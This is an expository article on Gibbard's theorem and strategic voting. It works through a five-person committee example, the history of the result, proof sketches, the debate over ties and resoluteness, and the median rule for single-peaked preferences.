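# Gibbard's theorem and what it does and does not imply about strategic voting

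## Elections, ballots and honest votes

Gibbard's theorem is a result in the mathematical theory of voting. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, the American philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) proved that any procedure that doesn't involve chance, can produce three or more outcomes, and isn't controlled by a single person leaves someone without a ballot that is best whatever the others do. The theorem does not imply that all voting systems are equally open to manipulation, or that an honest vote is usually a mistake. Explaining why takes about a dozen definitions, which can be illustrated with a committee of five.

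### A committee of five

Ines, Jonas, Karim, Lucy and Marta must pick a city for their yearly meeting: Athens, Berlin or Cairo. The cities are the *candidates*. (Much of the literature says "alternatives", since a candidate in this sense can be a person, a city or a tax rate.) Each member has a *preference ranking*, an order of the cities from best to worst, and to keep things simple no member is indifferent between two of them. Here are their rankings, in a pattern that comes from Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, a set of Harvard lecture notes:

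| | Ines | Jonas | Karim | Lucy | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Athens | Cairo | Cairo | Berlin | Berlin |
| Second | Cairo | Berlin | Berlin | Cairo | Cairo |
| Third | Berlin | Athens | Athens | Athens | Athens |

A list of this kind, with one entry for every voter, is called a *profile*. A profile can record either the voters' real preferences or the ones they report, and the two can differ.

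A *ballot* is what a member hands in, such as a whole ranking or a single name, depending on the system. A *voting rule* picks one winner for every possible set of ballots. This committee uses plurality, under which each member names one city and the city with the most ballots wins. Five ballots can split two, two and one, so the committee also needs a *tie-breaking rule*. It chooses the tied city nearest its office in Prague, which puts Berlin first, then Athens, then Cairo. In a group this size, the tie-breaking rule decides many elections, including some of those below.

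A rule must name a winner for every possible profile. Three cities can be ranked in six orders, so five members can produce 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 profiles. For this committee, a rule that works from rankings amounts to a table with 7,776 rows and a winning city in each. Plurality gives one such table, "Ines always gets her first choice" gives another, and "Berlin always wins" gives a third. The number of possible tables is 3 to the power 7,776, which has more than 3,700 digits. Gibbard's theorem covers all of them, and nobody could have proved it by checking rules one at a time.

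A *sincere ballot* is one that reports the voter's true preferences. Under plurality voting, that means naming her favourite. Some systems allow several sincere ballots, the best-known being approval voting, where a voter marks as many candidates as she likes.

### Two cities: honesty cannot hurt

Suppose Athens drops out, leaving Berlin and Cairo, and the majority decides. Lucy prefers Berlin. She has no idea what the other four will do, but only five things can happen:

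| The other four ballots | Result if Lucy names Berlin | Result if Lucy names Cairo |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Berlin, 0 Cairo | Berlin | Berlin |
| 3 Berlin, 1 Cairo | Berlin | Berlin |
| 2 Berlin, 2 Cairo | Berlin | Cairo |
| 1 Berlin, 3 Cairo | Cairo | Cairo |
| 0 Berlin, 4 Cairo | Cairo | Cairo |

In the middle row Lucy is *pivotal*, meaning that her ballot changes the result given the other ballots. Naming Berlin there gets her Berlin, and in the other four rows her ballot makes no difference. The sincere ballot therefore serves her at least as well as the insincere one in every row. Game theorists call an action with that property a *dominant strategy*, where "strategy" means only a choice of what to do and doesn't imply cunning. A voting rule is *strategyproof* if the sincere ballot is a dominant strategy for every voter, whatever her preferences.

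Lucy can ignore polls and corridor gossip, and she loses nothing if she is badly wrong about her colleagues.

The same reasoning works for any number of voters, and Procaccia and colleagues explain it in two steps. If a voter's preferred option is already winning, she has nothing to gain by voting differently. If it is losing, changing her ballot would only take a vote from that option and give it to the other. The argument still holds with a fixed tie-breaking rule, because an extra ballot for Berlin can never turn a win for Berlin into a loss.

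Majority rule has that last property, but not every two-option rule does. If the committee sent the meeting to the city with *fewer* ballots, Lucy would do best to name Cairo whatever the others did, so her dominant strategy would be an insincere ballot. Gibbard's proof uses this distinction between sincerity and dominance.

### Three cities: the argument breaks

Now suppose Athens is an option again. If all five members vote sincerely, Berlin and Cairo get two ballots each and Athens gets one, from Ines. The tie goes to Berlin, which she likes least. If she had voted for Cairo, it would have won with three ballots, and she would have preferred that result.

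Her ballot for Cairo is a *profitable misreport*, meaning an insincere ballot that, given the other ballots, yields an outcome the voter prefers to the one her sincere ballot yields. For rules that take rankings, R denotes the profile of true rankings and f(R) the winner under rule f. Voter i has a profitable misreport at R if changing only her ranking gives a profile R′ such that f(R′) is above f(R) in her *true* ranking.

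The reasoning that worked for Lucy fails for Ines because there are now three cities. When there are only two, taking a ballot away from one's favourite means giving it to the only rival. Ines can instead move her ballot from Athens to her second choice. This hurts Athens, but Athens was going to lose anyway. The contest was between Berlin and Cairo, and a ballot for Athens does not help decide it.

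One might conclude that Ines should simply name Cairo every time. She shouldn't. Compare two of the situations she might face:

| The other four ballots | Ines names Athens | Ines names Cairo | Ines names Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Berlin, 2 Cairo | Berlin | Cairo | Berlin |
| 2 Berlin, 2 Athens | Athens | Berlin | Berlin |

Naming Cairo is Ines's best vote in the first row. In the second, it turns a win for her favourite into a tie that goes to Berlin. No single ballot is best in both rows, so Ines has no dominant strategy. Her best ballot depends on how the other four vote, and she has to cast it without seeing theirs.

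A strategic vote based on a wrong guess can leave a voter worse off than an honest one. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Toby Walsh, gives a three-voter example that fits the committee on a day when Karim and Marta are away. Ines prefers Athens to Cairo and Cairo to Berlin, and she expects Jonas to name Cairo and Lucy to name Berlin. Naming Athens would make a three-way tie, which goes to Berlin, so she names Cairo, and Cairo wins by two to one. Conitzer and Walsh specify that their voter "knows (or strongly suspects)" how the others will vote, and the example depends on that condition. Suppose Jonas changed his mind overnight and names Athens. An honest ballot from Ines would now give Athens two votes and the win, but her ballot for Cairo creates a three-way tie, and the meeting goes to Berlin, her last choice.

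### What "manipulable" means

A voting rule is *manipulable* if, in at least one profile, some voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. One of the 7,776 profiles is enough, so the profile in the first table proves that plurality with this tie-breaking rule is manipulable. A rule that takes rankings is strategyproof exactly when it is not manipulable.

The standard is demanding, and a voter learns little about any particular election from the label. Suppose Lucy had ranked Cairo first and nothing else had changed. Cairo would have three of the five sincere ballots, and neither Ines nor Marta could change the result alone. Nobody at that meeting could gain by misreporting, yet the rule would still be manipulable. Even when a voter could gain, she has to find the right misreport, which takes information about the other ballots and sometimes a good deal of calculation. So a rule can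 be manipulable when Ines has no way to gain, and she can have a way to gain that she is unable to work out.

"Manipulation" is a technical term here and implies no blame. Conitzer and Walsh grant in a footnote that one may not consider strategic voting "manipulative" in the ordinary sense, and they use the word only for strategically misreporting one's preferences. Schmeidler and Sonnenschein (1974) used the word "cheatproof" in their title, *The Possibility of a Cheatproof Social Choice Function*, which makes strategic voting sound like an offence. Mark Satterthwaite, according to Eichinger's (2009) slides on his work, *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, contrasted a "sincere" strategy with a "sophisticated" one, and "sophisticated" is closer to a compliment. The mathematics is the same whichever term is used, and whether strategic voting is objectionable is a separate question.

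"Strategic voting" has a narrow and a broad sense. In his abstract, Gibbard uses the term only for securing a preferred outcome by misrepresenting one's preferences. In the broad sense, a *strategic vote* is any ballot chosen based on how the voter expects others to vote. The broad sense is more convenient when a system allows several sincere ballots, because a voter can choose among them strategically without misreporting anything.

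### From Borda to Satterthwaite

People discussed strategic voting long before anyone had a theory of it. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, point to discussions by the Roman author Pliny the Younger and the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull.

The best-known early remark is from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French scholar. He presented his ideas on elections to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770, and the Academy printed them in its volume for 1781 as *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*. He objected to plurality voting for a reason unrelated to dishonest voters. He showed that with three or more candidates, a majority may prefer each of the others to the one with the most votes. He proposed that electors rank the candidates, who would receive points by rank.

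The remedy gave electors a new way to vote strategically. The lecture slides *La pensée politique francophone* quote the politician and scholar Pierre Daunou on what happened at the Institut, the learned body that replaced the old royal academies, after it adopted the method. Electors helped their favourite by deliberately placing his most dangerous competitors at the bottom of their lists. According to the same slides, Borda answered this sort of criticism by saying that his ballot was made only for honest people. In English, Procaccia and colleagues quote him as saying "My rule is intended for honest men!", while Shah's Toronto lecture slides, *Voting 2*, have "My scheme is intended only for honest men!" None of the three sources gives a reference, so the exact wording should be treated with some caution. Borda's position is coherent enough, since a method may work well for people who use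 it in good faith without being guaranteed to work for anyone else. But it leaves open whether a cleverer method could work without good faith.

Nobody put that question in general form for a long time. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work around 1950 founded the modern theory of collective choice, mentioned strategic voting without analysing it, according to Barberà and colleagues. He did prove a related theorem, that with three or more candidates, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result.

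In *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules*, the economist William Vickrey (1960) linked the strategic misrepresentation of preferences to two of Arrow's conditions. Vlek (2009) explains the connection in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on Gibbard's 1973 paper. One condition requires the group's ordering of any two candidates to depend only on how the voters order those two. The other requires that a candidate who rises in some voters' rankings not fall in the group's. Vickrey held that any method meeting both conditions is immune to misrepresentation, and he conjectured that any immune method must meet both. If he was right, Arrow's impossibility theorem would also be an obstacle to finding an immune method.

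A year later, the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson made a blunter guess. Their article in *Econometrica* was mainly about when majority voting has a stable outcome, but in its opening pages they wrote that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which no voter can ever gain by voting insincerely. Salles notes in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* that they stated the conjecture very clearly but only in passing. They offered no general proof, and no one published one for another twelve years.

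Two proofs then arrived almost together. Gibbard's paper, whose abstract opens with the conjecture, appeared in *Econometrica* in July 1973. He proved the conjecture through a broader theorem about any procedure that turns people's actions into outcomes, whether or not those actions look like votes. Satterthwaite proved the result for voting rules in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, also in 1973, and circulated a discussion paper that year, *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure*. His journal article followed in 1975. Eichinger notes that Satterthwaite wrote the article after reading Gibbard's proof, though he had found the theorem independently. By then, Schmeidler and Sonnenschein had already credited both men in a paper dated May 1974 and subtitled "A Theorem of A. Gibbard and M. Satterthwaite". The version for voting rules has carried both names ever since.

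## What Gibbard's theorem says and how it is proved

Gibbard did not set out his theorem in terms of elections. He worked with *game forms*. A game form is a procedure that turns people's actions into an outcome, described without saying what anyone wants. There are n people, and each has a set of actions open to her: S₁ for the first person, S₂ for the second, and so on. If X is the set of possible outcomes, the game form is a function

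g: S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → X

with one outcome for every combination of actions. The committee's plurality vote is a game form in which each member has three actions, one per city. With ranked ballots, she would have six.

The actions can be ballots, sealed bids, marks out of ten or raised hands. They can also be plans, as Vlek points out, so the definition covers procedures with several rounds. Suppose the committee votes, drops the city with the fewest ballots and votes again on the other two. A member's action is then a plan that specifies which city to name first and which to name in the second round for each pair that might be left. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 such plans, and the runoff is a function of five of them, one from each member.

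### A game form has no honest action

Under the odd procedure described earlier, the meeting goes to whichever of Berlin and Cairo gets *fewer* ballots. Lucy prefers Berlin, so she does best to name Cairo. Her ballot is a lie if the committee understands it to mean "this is my favourite", but it is truthful if they understand it to mean "spare me this one". The game form specifies only which ballots lead to which results, and it is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether she is being honest.

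So before anyone can talk about manipulation, they have to add something to g. For each person i they need a function σᵢ that picks out, for every preference she might have, the action that honestly expresses it. Writing Pᵢ for person i's preference, Vlek gives the resulting voting rule as

v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)).

Manipulability is a property of g and the σs together.

Defining a dominant strategy, or dominant action, requires a preference over the outcomes but no notion of honesty. Gibbard called a game form *straightforward* if every person has a dominant action for every preference she might have. The fewest-ballots procedure is straightforward on either reading of the ballot.

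A *dictator* for a game form is a person who, for each possible outcome x in X, has an action that yields x whatever the others do.

**Gibbard's theorem.** Every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

Gibbard's theorem does not require the voting procedure to be fair. It still applies if the procedure gives Ines ten ballots and Marta one, or requires a two-thirds majority for Cairo.

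### The version for ranked ballots

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule for ranked ballots with at least three possible winners is either dictatorial or manipulable. This follows from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose such a rule has no dictator. Then it is not straightforward, so some voter with some preference has no dominant ballot. Since her sincere ballot is not dominant, there is a set of ballots from the others against which a different ballot gets her a winner she prefers. That ballot is a profitable misreport, so the rule is manipulable. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) confirms that the theorem holds whether or not the ballots let voters express indifference between candidates.

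Textbooks word the condition about three winners differently. The handbook version in Conitzer and Walsh assumes three or more candidates and exempts "imposing" rules, meaning those under which at least one candidate never wins under any profile. Endriss (2013), in *Strategic Manipulation*, uses the weaker requirement that at least three candidates can win. The difference matters if the committee has five cities on the ballot and uses a rule that never picks a particular city because that city has no suitable hotel. The rule is imposing, so the handbook version leaves open whether it is manipulable, but the other four cities can still win, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

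The version for game forms is the stronger of the two because it covers every formula for turning preferences into actions, not just the honest one. For example, a voter might replace "rank them as you see them" with "always put the more dangerous rival last". Unless the procedure has a dictator or fewer than three possible outcomes, no set of such formulas can give every voter a ballot that is best in all circumstances.

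### Some voter, some election

The conclusion of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has a particular logical form. Write R₋ᵢ for the ballots of everyone except voter i. A rule f with three possible winners and no dictator is manipulable, which means:

*There exist* a voter i, a true ranking Rᵢ, other voters' ballots R₋ᵢ and a misreport Rᵢ′ such that Rᵢ ranks f(Rᵢ′, R₋ᵢ) above f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ).

The theorem is an existence claim. In each of the committee's 7,776 profiles, each of the five members could submit any of five false rankings, which makes 194,400 possible misreports. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of these gives the member who submits it a result they prefer to the one they would get by voting truthfully.

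The theorem does not imply that every voter can gain by misreporting. Suppose the committee holds a plurality vote but discards Marta's ballot. The rule still has three possible winners and no dictator, so it is manipulable, but Marta can never gain by misreporting. The theorem also does not imply that some voter can gain in every election. When Lucy ranked Cairo first, nobody at the meeting could.

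For game forms, there is a person and a preference such that, for *every* action that person could take, some behaviour by the others makes it a mistake. That behaviour may differ from one action to the next. Ines was in this position under plurality, where one split of the other four ballots made voting for Athens a mistake and a different split made voting for Cairo a mistake.

In 1973 Gibbard made clear, in Vlek's paraphrase, that a manipulable system is one with no guarantee against manipulation, not one that people are always in a position to manipulate. Ignorance, integrity or stupidity may prevent them. In his 1977 paper Gibbard wrote this into the definition, calling a scheme manipulable if someone manipulates it in some "logically possible situation". *The Geometry of Manipulation*, a later paper on how often such situations arise, also specifies in its definition that the manipulator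 knows the rankings the other voters have given.

Vlek also quotes *The Blackwell Guide to Social and Political Philosophy*, which calls the ignorance and stupidity in question "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". That seems right, and it makes Gibbard's caution more important, because voters normally don't know how others will vote.

### A dictator does not guarantee honesty

The theorem runs in one direction only. Straightforwardness with three outcomes implies a dictator, but a dictator doesn't imply straightforwardness.

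Suppose the committee uses ranked ballots that allow ties. If Ines ranks one city alone at the top, the meeting goes there. If she ties several cities at the top, the other four members hold a plurality vote among those cities. Ines is a dictator, since she can secure any city by ranking it alone at the top. This year, however, she has no preference and ties all three. Jonas and Karim vote for Cairo, and Lucy votes for Berlin. Marta prefers Athens to Berlin and Berlin to Cairo. If she votes sincerely, Cairo wins. If she puts Berlin first instead, Berlin ties with Cairo and wins on the tie-break. Marta prefers that result, so the rule is manipulable even though it has a dictator.

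Gibbard describes a dictatorship without this flaw. When the dictator has several favourites, a "prime henchman" chooses among them, and a fixed list settles any further ties. No one, including the dictator and the henchman, can gain by lying.

If ballots can't contain ties, a dictator always gets her first choice and nobody else's ballot matters. This is why *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) can state the theorem for strict rankings as an equivalence: with more than two candidates, a rule under which every candidate can win is strategyproof if and only if it is a dictatorship.

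### Two voters and three cities

The smallest interesting case, with two voters and three candidates, gives a good idea of why the theorem is true. Nurmi's *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences* outlines a proof that goes through all 36 profiles in this case, although a handful are enough, and then extends the result to larger elections.

Suppose Ines and Jonas are the only voters, their voting rule is strategyproof, and any of the three cities can win. Nurmi's outline begins by showing that such a rule meets the *Pareto condition*, under which a city cannot win if both voters rank some other city above it. ABC denotes the ballot that ranks Athens first, Berlin second and Cairo third.

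Ines reports ABC and Jonas reports BAC. Both put Athens above Cairo, so Cairo can't win. Suppose Athens wins. We now keep Ines's ballot fixed and consider what Jonas can do by changing his.

If Jonas's true ranking is BAC, he has got his second choice and would prefer Berlin. Because the rule is strategyproof, no ballot of his can produce Berlin. Now suppose he reports BCA. Cairo can't win, because both voters rank Berlin above it, and Berlin can't win either, so the winner is Athens. But Athens is last in BCA. If any other ballot from Jonas produced a different city, he would have a profitable misreport when BCA was his true ranking. So Athens wins whatever ballot he submits.

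The outcome in a single profile therefore implies that Ines can force Athens. If Berlin had won instead, the same argument with the roles exchanged would imply that Jonas can force Berlin.

The same argument shows that for any two different cities x and y, either Ines can force x or Jonas can force y. Ines can force Athens, so Jonas can't force Berlin or Cairo; otherwise, the two of them could force different cities at once. With x = Cairo and y = Berlin, Ines can force Cairo because Jonas can't force Berlin. With x = Berlin and y = Cairo, she can force Berlin as well, so she is a dictator.

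### Choices that contain a ranking

Gibbard proved the general case by showing that a group ranking can be constructed from any straightforward game form, and that Arrow's theorem applies to this ranking. Arrow's theorem concerns group rankings, not single winners, and Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* observes that asking for a group ranking may be asking too much. A committee that only has to pick a city, for example, doesn't need a complete ranking. Gibbard's proof shows that dropping the ranking doesn't let the committee escape Arrow's conclusion if its voting procedure is straightforward.

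Gibbard's proof allows people to be indifferent between outcomes and uses a fixed order to break their ties. Leaving out indifference shortens the argument without changing the idea.

**Choose the dominant actions.** Let g be a straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes. For each person i and each ranking Pᵢ, let σᵢ(Pᵢ) be a dominant action for i when her ranking is Pᵢ. For a profile P, let v(P) be the outcome of g when each person i takes σᵢ(Pᵢ). A person who reports her true ranking is assigned an action that is dominant for her, so she cannot gain by lying. Therefore v is a strategyproof rule for ranked ballots, even if g does not resemble an election.

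For a profile P and a set Z of outcomes, let P∗Z be the profile made from P by moving the members of Z to the top of everyone's ranking. Each person keeps her own order within Z, and everyone ranks the remaining outcomes in the same order, chosen once and for all. In the committee's original profile, lifting Berlin and Cairo to the top changes Ines's ranking from Athens, Cairo, Berlin to Cairo, Berlin, Athens. The other four already had Athens last, so their rankings don't change.

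The proof constructs a group ranking by comparing outcomes two at a time. It ranks x above y if x wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, that is, if v(P∗{x, y}) = x.

This definition could fail in two ways. A third outcome might win even though everyone ranks x and y at the top, or the comparisons might be circular, with x above y, y above z and z above x. The proof rules out both by changing people's actions or rankings one person at a time and finding the step at which the outcome changes.

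We first rule out a third outcome. Suppose everyone ranks all members of a set Z above everything else. Since every outcome in X is possible, some combination of actions produces a member of Z. We replace those actions one by one with the dominant actions for this profile. If a replacement moved the outcome out of Z, the person whose action changed would have done better to keep her old one, so her new action would not be dominant. The outcome therefore stays in Z. In particular, when everyone has x and y on top, one of the two wins.

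Ruling out circles takes a little more work. Suppose v(P) = x, and let P′ be another profile in which nobody has moved anything from below x to above it. Then x still wins. To prove this, switch people from their old rankings to their new ones, one at a time, and suppose the winner changes. Let Marta be the first person whose switch changes it, from x to w. If her new ranking puts x above w, she would gain by reporting the old ranking when the new one is her true ranking. If her new ranking puts w above x, then her old one did too, because she moved nothing from below x to above it. In that case she would gain by reporting the new ranking when the old one is her true ranking. Both cases contradict the assumption that nobody can gain by misreporting under v.

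If we lift any three outcomes to the top, one of them, x, wins. If we lift only x and one of the others, y, nothing new moves above x, so x wins again and is therefore above y in the group ranking. The same argument puts x above the third outcome, z. Every trio therefore contains an outcome that beats the other two, so no three outcomes can form a cycle in the group ranking.

### Arrow's conditions and Arrow's dictator

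Bonanno lists five conditions in Arrow's theorem. The ranking just constructed meets four of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Why the constructed ranking meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every profile | Everyone has a dominant action for every preference |
| Rationality | The result is a proper ranking, without circles | Every trio has an outcome that beats the other two |
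| Unanimity | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | Lifting x and y puts x first on every ballot, so x wins |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how individuals order those two | Lifting x and y replaces all other information with a fixed order |

The fifth condition is that nobody is a dictator, and Arrow proved that no method meets all five when there are three or more outcomes. So there is a dictator, and whenever she prefers x to y, the constructed ranking puts x above y.

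It is surprising that such mild conditions should have this effect. New proofs still appear, *Dictatorial profiles* (2026) among them, but one of the classic arguments is short enough to give here. Call a group of people *decisive* if, whenever all its members prefer one outcome to another, the group ranking agrees with them, whatever everyone else thinks. By unanimity, all the people together are decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts and consider this profile:

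| | First part | Second part | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | y | z |
| Second | y | z | x |
| Third | z | x | y |

Both parts prefer y to z, so the group ranking has y above z. If it also has y above x, the second part has prevailed over everyone else, since nobody outside it prefers y to x. If it has x above y, then x is also above z, and the first part has prevailed over everyone else, since nobody outside it prefers x to z.

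So one of the parts has won a comparison with everyone else opposed. By independence, it always wins that comparison when everyone else is opposed. It also wins other comparisons. Suppose it prevailed for x over z. Let its members rank x, then z, then some w, and let everyone else put z above both x and w. The part gets x above z, and unanimity gives z above w, so x is above w no matter how the others order x and w. Similar steps cover every pair. The part that prevailed is therefore a decisive group, smaller than the one it came from. One can split it in the same way, and repeat this until a single person is left.

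*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* gives a version of this argument for voting rules that does not use group rankings. A coalition *blocks* y by x if y never wins when all the coalition's members prefer x to y. Under a strategyproof rule where every candidate can win, the coalitions that block every candidate by every other candidate have the same structure as decisive groups in Arrow's theorem, and the argument again leads to a coalition of one voter.

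### From the ranking back to the game

Arrow's dictator controls a ranking constructed only for the proof, but Gibbard's theorem is about g. It remains to show that she can force outcomes in g.

Let the dictator be Karim. Choose an outcome x and a ranking with x at the top, and let t be Karim's dominant action for that ranking. We claim that t secures x whatever the others do.

Suppose it doesn't, and that some combination of actions by the others produces y when Karim does t. Suppose also that all the others have y as their favourite, and replace their actions, one by one, with the dominant actions for such rankings. The outcome remains y throughout, because a person's dominant action gives her her favourite whenever another of her actions would. So v gives y for a profile in which Karim has x first and everyone else has y first. Now move x and y to the top of all the rankings. This puts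 nothing new above y, since Karim already had x above y and the others have y first. So y still wins, and the constructed ranking has y above x. This is a contradiction, because Karim prefers x to y and his preferences always prevail in that ranking.

The contradiction shows that t secures x. Since x could have been any outcome, Karim is a dictator for g, and the proof is complete.

### Why the proof is no help to a voter

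If the same argument is applied to a rule without a dictator, it must fail at some step, and at that step a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Plurality illustrates the kind of voting advice one might draw from the proof.

In the committee's original profile, Berlin wins on the tie-break. Now we move Berlin and Cairo to the top of every ballot. No option that was below Berlin on any ballot is now above it, so Berlin would still win under a strategyproof rule. Under plurality, Cairo wins by three to two. Only Ines's ballot changed, and her switch is the same profitable misreport as before.

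That was luck. Let the committee grow to nine members, with the same tie-breaking rule. Four rank the cities Berlin, Cairo, Athens. Two rank them Cairo, Berlin, Athens. Three share Ines's ranking of Athens, Cairo, Berlin. Again lift Berlin and Cairo, changing one ballot at a time:

| Ballots | Berlin | Cairo | Athens | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rankings | 4 | 2 | 3 | Berlin |
| One Athens supporter has switched | 4 | 3 | 2 | Berlin |
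| Two have switched | 4 | 4 | 1 | Berlin, on the tie-break |
| All three have switched | 4 | 5 | 0 | Cairo |

The third switch changes the winner from Berlin to Cairo, which the person making it prefers. This misreport is profitable in the election in the third row, where two other members have put Cairo first. In the real election those two put Athens first, and nobody can gain by misreporting alone. The three Athens supporters could elect Cairo if they switched together, but that would be *coalitional manipulation*, a change of ballots by a group that gives all its members a result they prefer. Gibbard's theorem is about manipulation by individuals.

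The proof constructs a sequence of profiles and shows that somewhere along it, some voter must benefit from switching ballots. Where this happens doesn't matter for proving existence, but it matters to a voter, because she faces only one election and most of the profiles in the sequence are imaginary. In some cases the profitable misreport is from the new ballot back to the old one, which helps only a voter whose *true* ranking is the one invented for the proof. Even to reconstruct the sequence, she would have to know all the other ballots.

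### What if there is a tie?

There is a more technical reason to doubt that the theorem applies to real elections. A game form has exactly one outcome for each combination of actions, and a voting rule in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem must be *resolute*, meaning that it always has a single winner. Most voting systems, as people usually describe them, are not resolute. For example, "the candidate with the most votes wins" doesn't determine a winner when two candidates tie for first place.

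Nurmi concludes that the theorem applies directly to very few systems and so loses much of its dramatic effect. Endriss adds that no "natural" rule is resolute without a tie-breaking rule. In his example, two voters disagree about two candidates, and a rule can pick a single winner only by favouring one of the voters or one of the candidates. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, flatly deny that the theorem proves manipulability inescapable, as people often claim. They argue that ties may be rare, but the theorem assumes they are impossible, and perhaps some reasonable rule avoids manipulation by allowing a few.

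Gibbard's answer, as he recalled it in 1977, was that it makes no sense to study the manipulability of a system with ties without considering how they will be broken. This seems decisive for the committee. Its members know that ties go to the city nearest Prague, so plurality plus the tie-breaking rule is a resolute procedure, and the theorem covers it.

But voters don't always know what will happen after a tie. Duggan and Schwartz give the example of the US presidential election of 1824, which the House of Representatives decided. The House's choice surprised some voters more than others. In such a case voters may have different expectations, and someone who could manipulate the full procedure may not realise it, even if she knows everyone's preferences. Earlier theorems treated ties as lotteries, but they assumed that all voters agreed about the odds.

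Duggan and Schwartz's theorem drops that assumption. Their rules take strict rankings of at least three candidates and return a *set* of one or more winners. They prove that no such rule can meet four conditions at once: each candidate is among the winners for at least one profile; no voter's favourite is always the sole winner; the rule is free of manipulation, in a sense that needs some explaining; and the rule satisfies a limit on ties called *residual resoluteness*. This limit requires a single winner when all voters submit the same ranking, with x first and y second, and also when one of them swaps x and y. With five voters, for example, x and y can't tie after the swap, when four voters put x first and one puts y first. Duggan and Schwartz admit that the condition is restrictive for two voters, but it is hard to object to for larger electorates.

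When results are sets, a ranking of the candidates doesn't settle whether Ines prefers a tie between Athens and Berlin to a clear win for Cairo. Duggan and Schwartz therefore count a change of ballot as manipulation if, whatever odds the voter gives the tied candidates before and after the change, she could value the candidates in a way that fits her ranking and makes the change worthwhile. They show that this is equivalent to a simpler test: either the new set contains a candidate she prefers to everyone in the old set, which would tempt an optimist, or the old set contains a candidate she likes less than everyone in the new set, which a pessimist would want to avoid.

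Ines passes the test in the committee's original election. Without a tie-breaking rule, sincere ballots produce a tie between Berlin and Cairo. If she names Cairo instead, it wins outright, which rules out Berlin, her last choice. She doesn't need to assume anything about how the tie would have been broken.

Their proof, like Gibbard's, moves pairs of candidates to the top of every ballot to derive a group preference. Ties leave gaps in that preference, so the proof uses a variant of Arrow's theorem that allows for them.

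Still, Duggan and Schwartz's result depends on how they define manipulation. Their definition fixes the odds first, so the values that make the change worthwhile may depend on the odds. A stricter definition would require a single set of values that makes the change worthwhile *whatever* the odds. Duggan and Schwartz acknowledge that a rule can meet all their conditions under this stricter definition. In their example, with three voters and three candidates, the rule elects the *Condorcet winner*, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each other candidate taken one at a time, if there is one. Otherwise all three candidates tie.

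To see how this rule escapes, suppose Ines ranks the cities Athens, Cairo, Berlin; Jonas ranks them Cairo, Berlin, Athens; and Lucy, this time, ranks them Berlin, Athens, Cairo. Majorities prefer Athens to Cairo, Cairo to Berlin and Berlin to Athens, so there is no Condorcet winner and all three cities tie. If Ines reports Cairo first and Athens second, Cairo becomes the Condorcet winner. She has gained if she feared that the tie would end in Berlin, but if she was nearly sure that it would end in Athens, she has given up her favourite. This counts as manipulation under Duggan and Schwartz's own test but not under the stricter one. Nurmi reports that Peter Gärdenfors had already identified this rule as an exception to his own theorem when voters' rankings contain no ties. The theorem is that a rule is manipulable if it treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and always elects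 a Condorcet winner when there is one.

It is a real exception, but the committee can meet in only one city, so someone has to break the tie. If they use a fixed method that doesn't involve chance, the complete procedure gives one outcome for every set of ballots. It also has three possible outcomes and, unless the method is very peculiar, no dictator, so Gibbard's theorem applies to it.

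## Two systems where honesty is always best: the median rule and the random ballot

Gibbard's theorem of 1973 assumes that people may have any preferences and that chance plays no role. If either assumption fails, a procedure can have many possible outcomes and no dictator, and still give nobody a reason to vote dishonestly. The median rule does this when voters' preferences follow a certain pattern, and the random ballot does it by leaving part of the decision to chance.

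### Choosing a number

The committee has picked its city and now needs a budget. Karim and Lucy are away, so three people decide. Ines's ideal budget is €10,000, Jonas's is €20,000 and Marta's is €60,000. Under the *median rule*, each of them hands in a number and the middle number becomes the budget. If all three report their ideal budgets honestly, the budget is €20,000.

Jonas has his ideal. Ines finds 20 too high and Marta finds it too low, so they might consider reporting something else:

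| Voter | Her report | Budget, if the other two are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Ines (ideal 10) | 20 or less | 20 |
| Ines | Between 20 and 60 | The number she reports |
| Ines | 60 or more | 60 |
| Marta (ideal 60) | 20 or more | 20 |
| Marta | Between 10 and 20 | The number she reports |
| Marta | 10 or less | 10 |

Ines can only raise the budget and Marta can only lower it, so neither can gain by misreporting. If the reports were averaged instead, Marta could gain by exaggerating. The honest average is 30, and she could raise it to exactly 60 by reporting 150. The median depends only on which side of the middle her number falls, so exaggerating doesn't help her.

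The table covers one election, but the argument applies to any. Let the other two reports be a and b, with a no larger than b. If a voter's report lies between them, it becomes the budget. If it is lower than a, the budget is a, and if it is higher than b, the budget is b. She can therefore get any number from a to b, and reporting honestly always gives her the one closest to her ideal. She doesn't have to know a or b, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

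This works if her preference is *single-peaked*, meaning that she has one ideal number and likes other numbers less the farther they are from it in either direction. She may prefer either of two numbers on opposite sides of the peak, so the argument holds whether Ines prefers a budget of 0 to one of 20 or the reverse. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves the key step, which is that on any interval, the best point for such a voter is the median of the two endpoints and her ideal.

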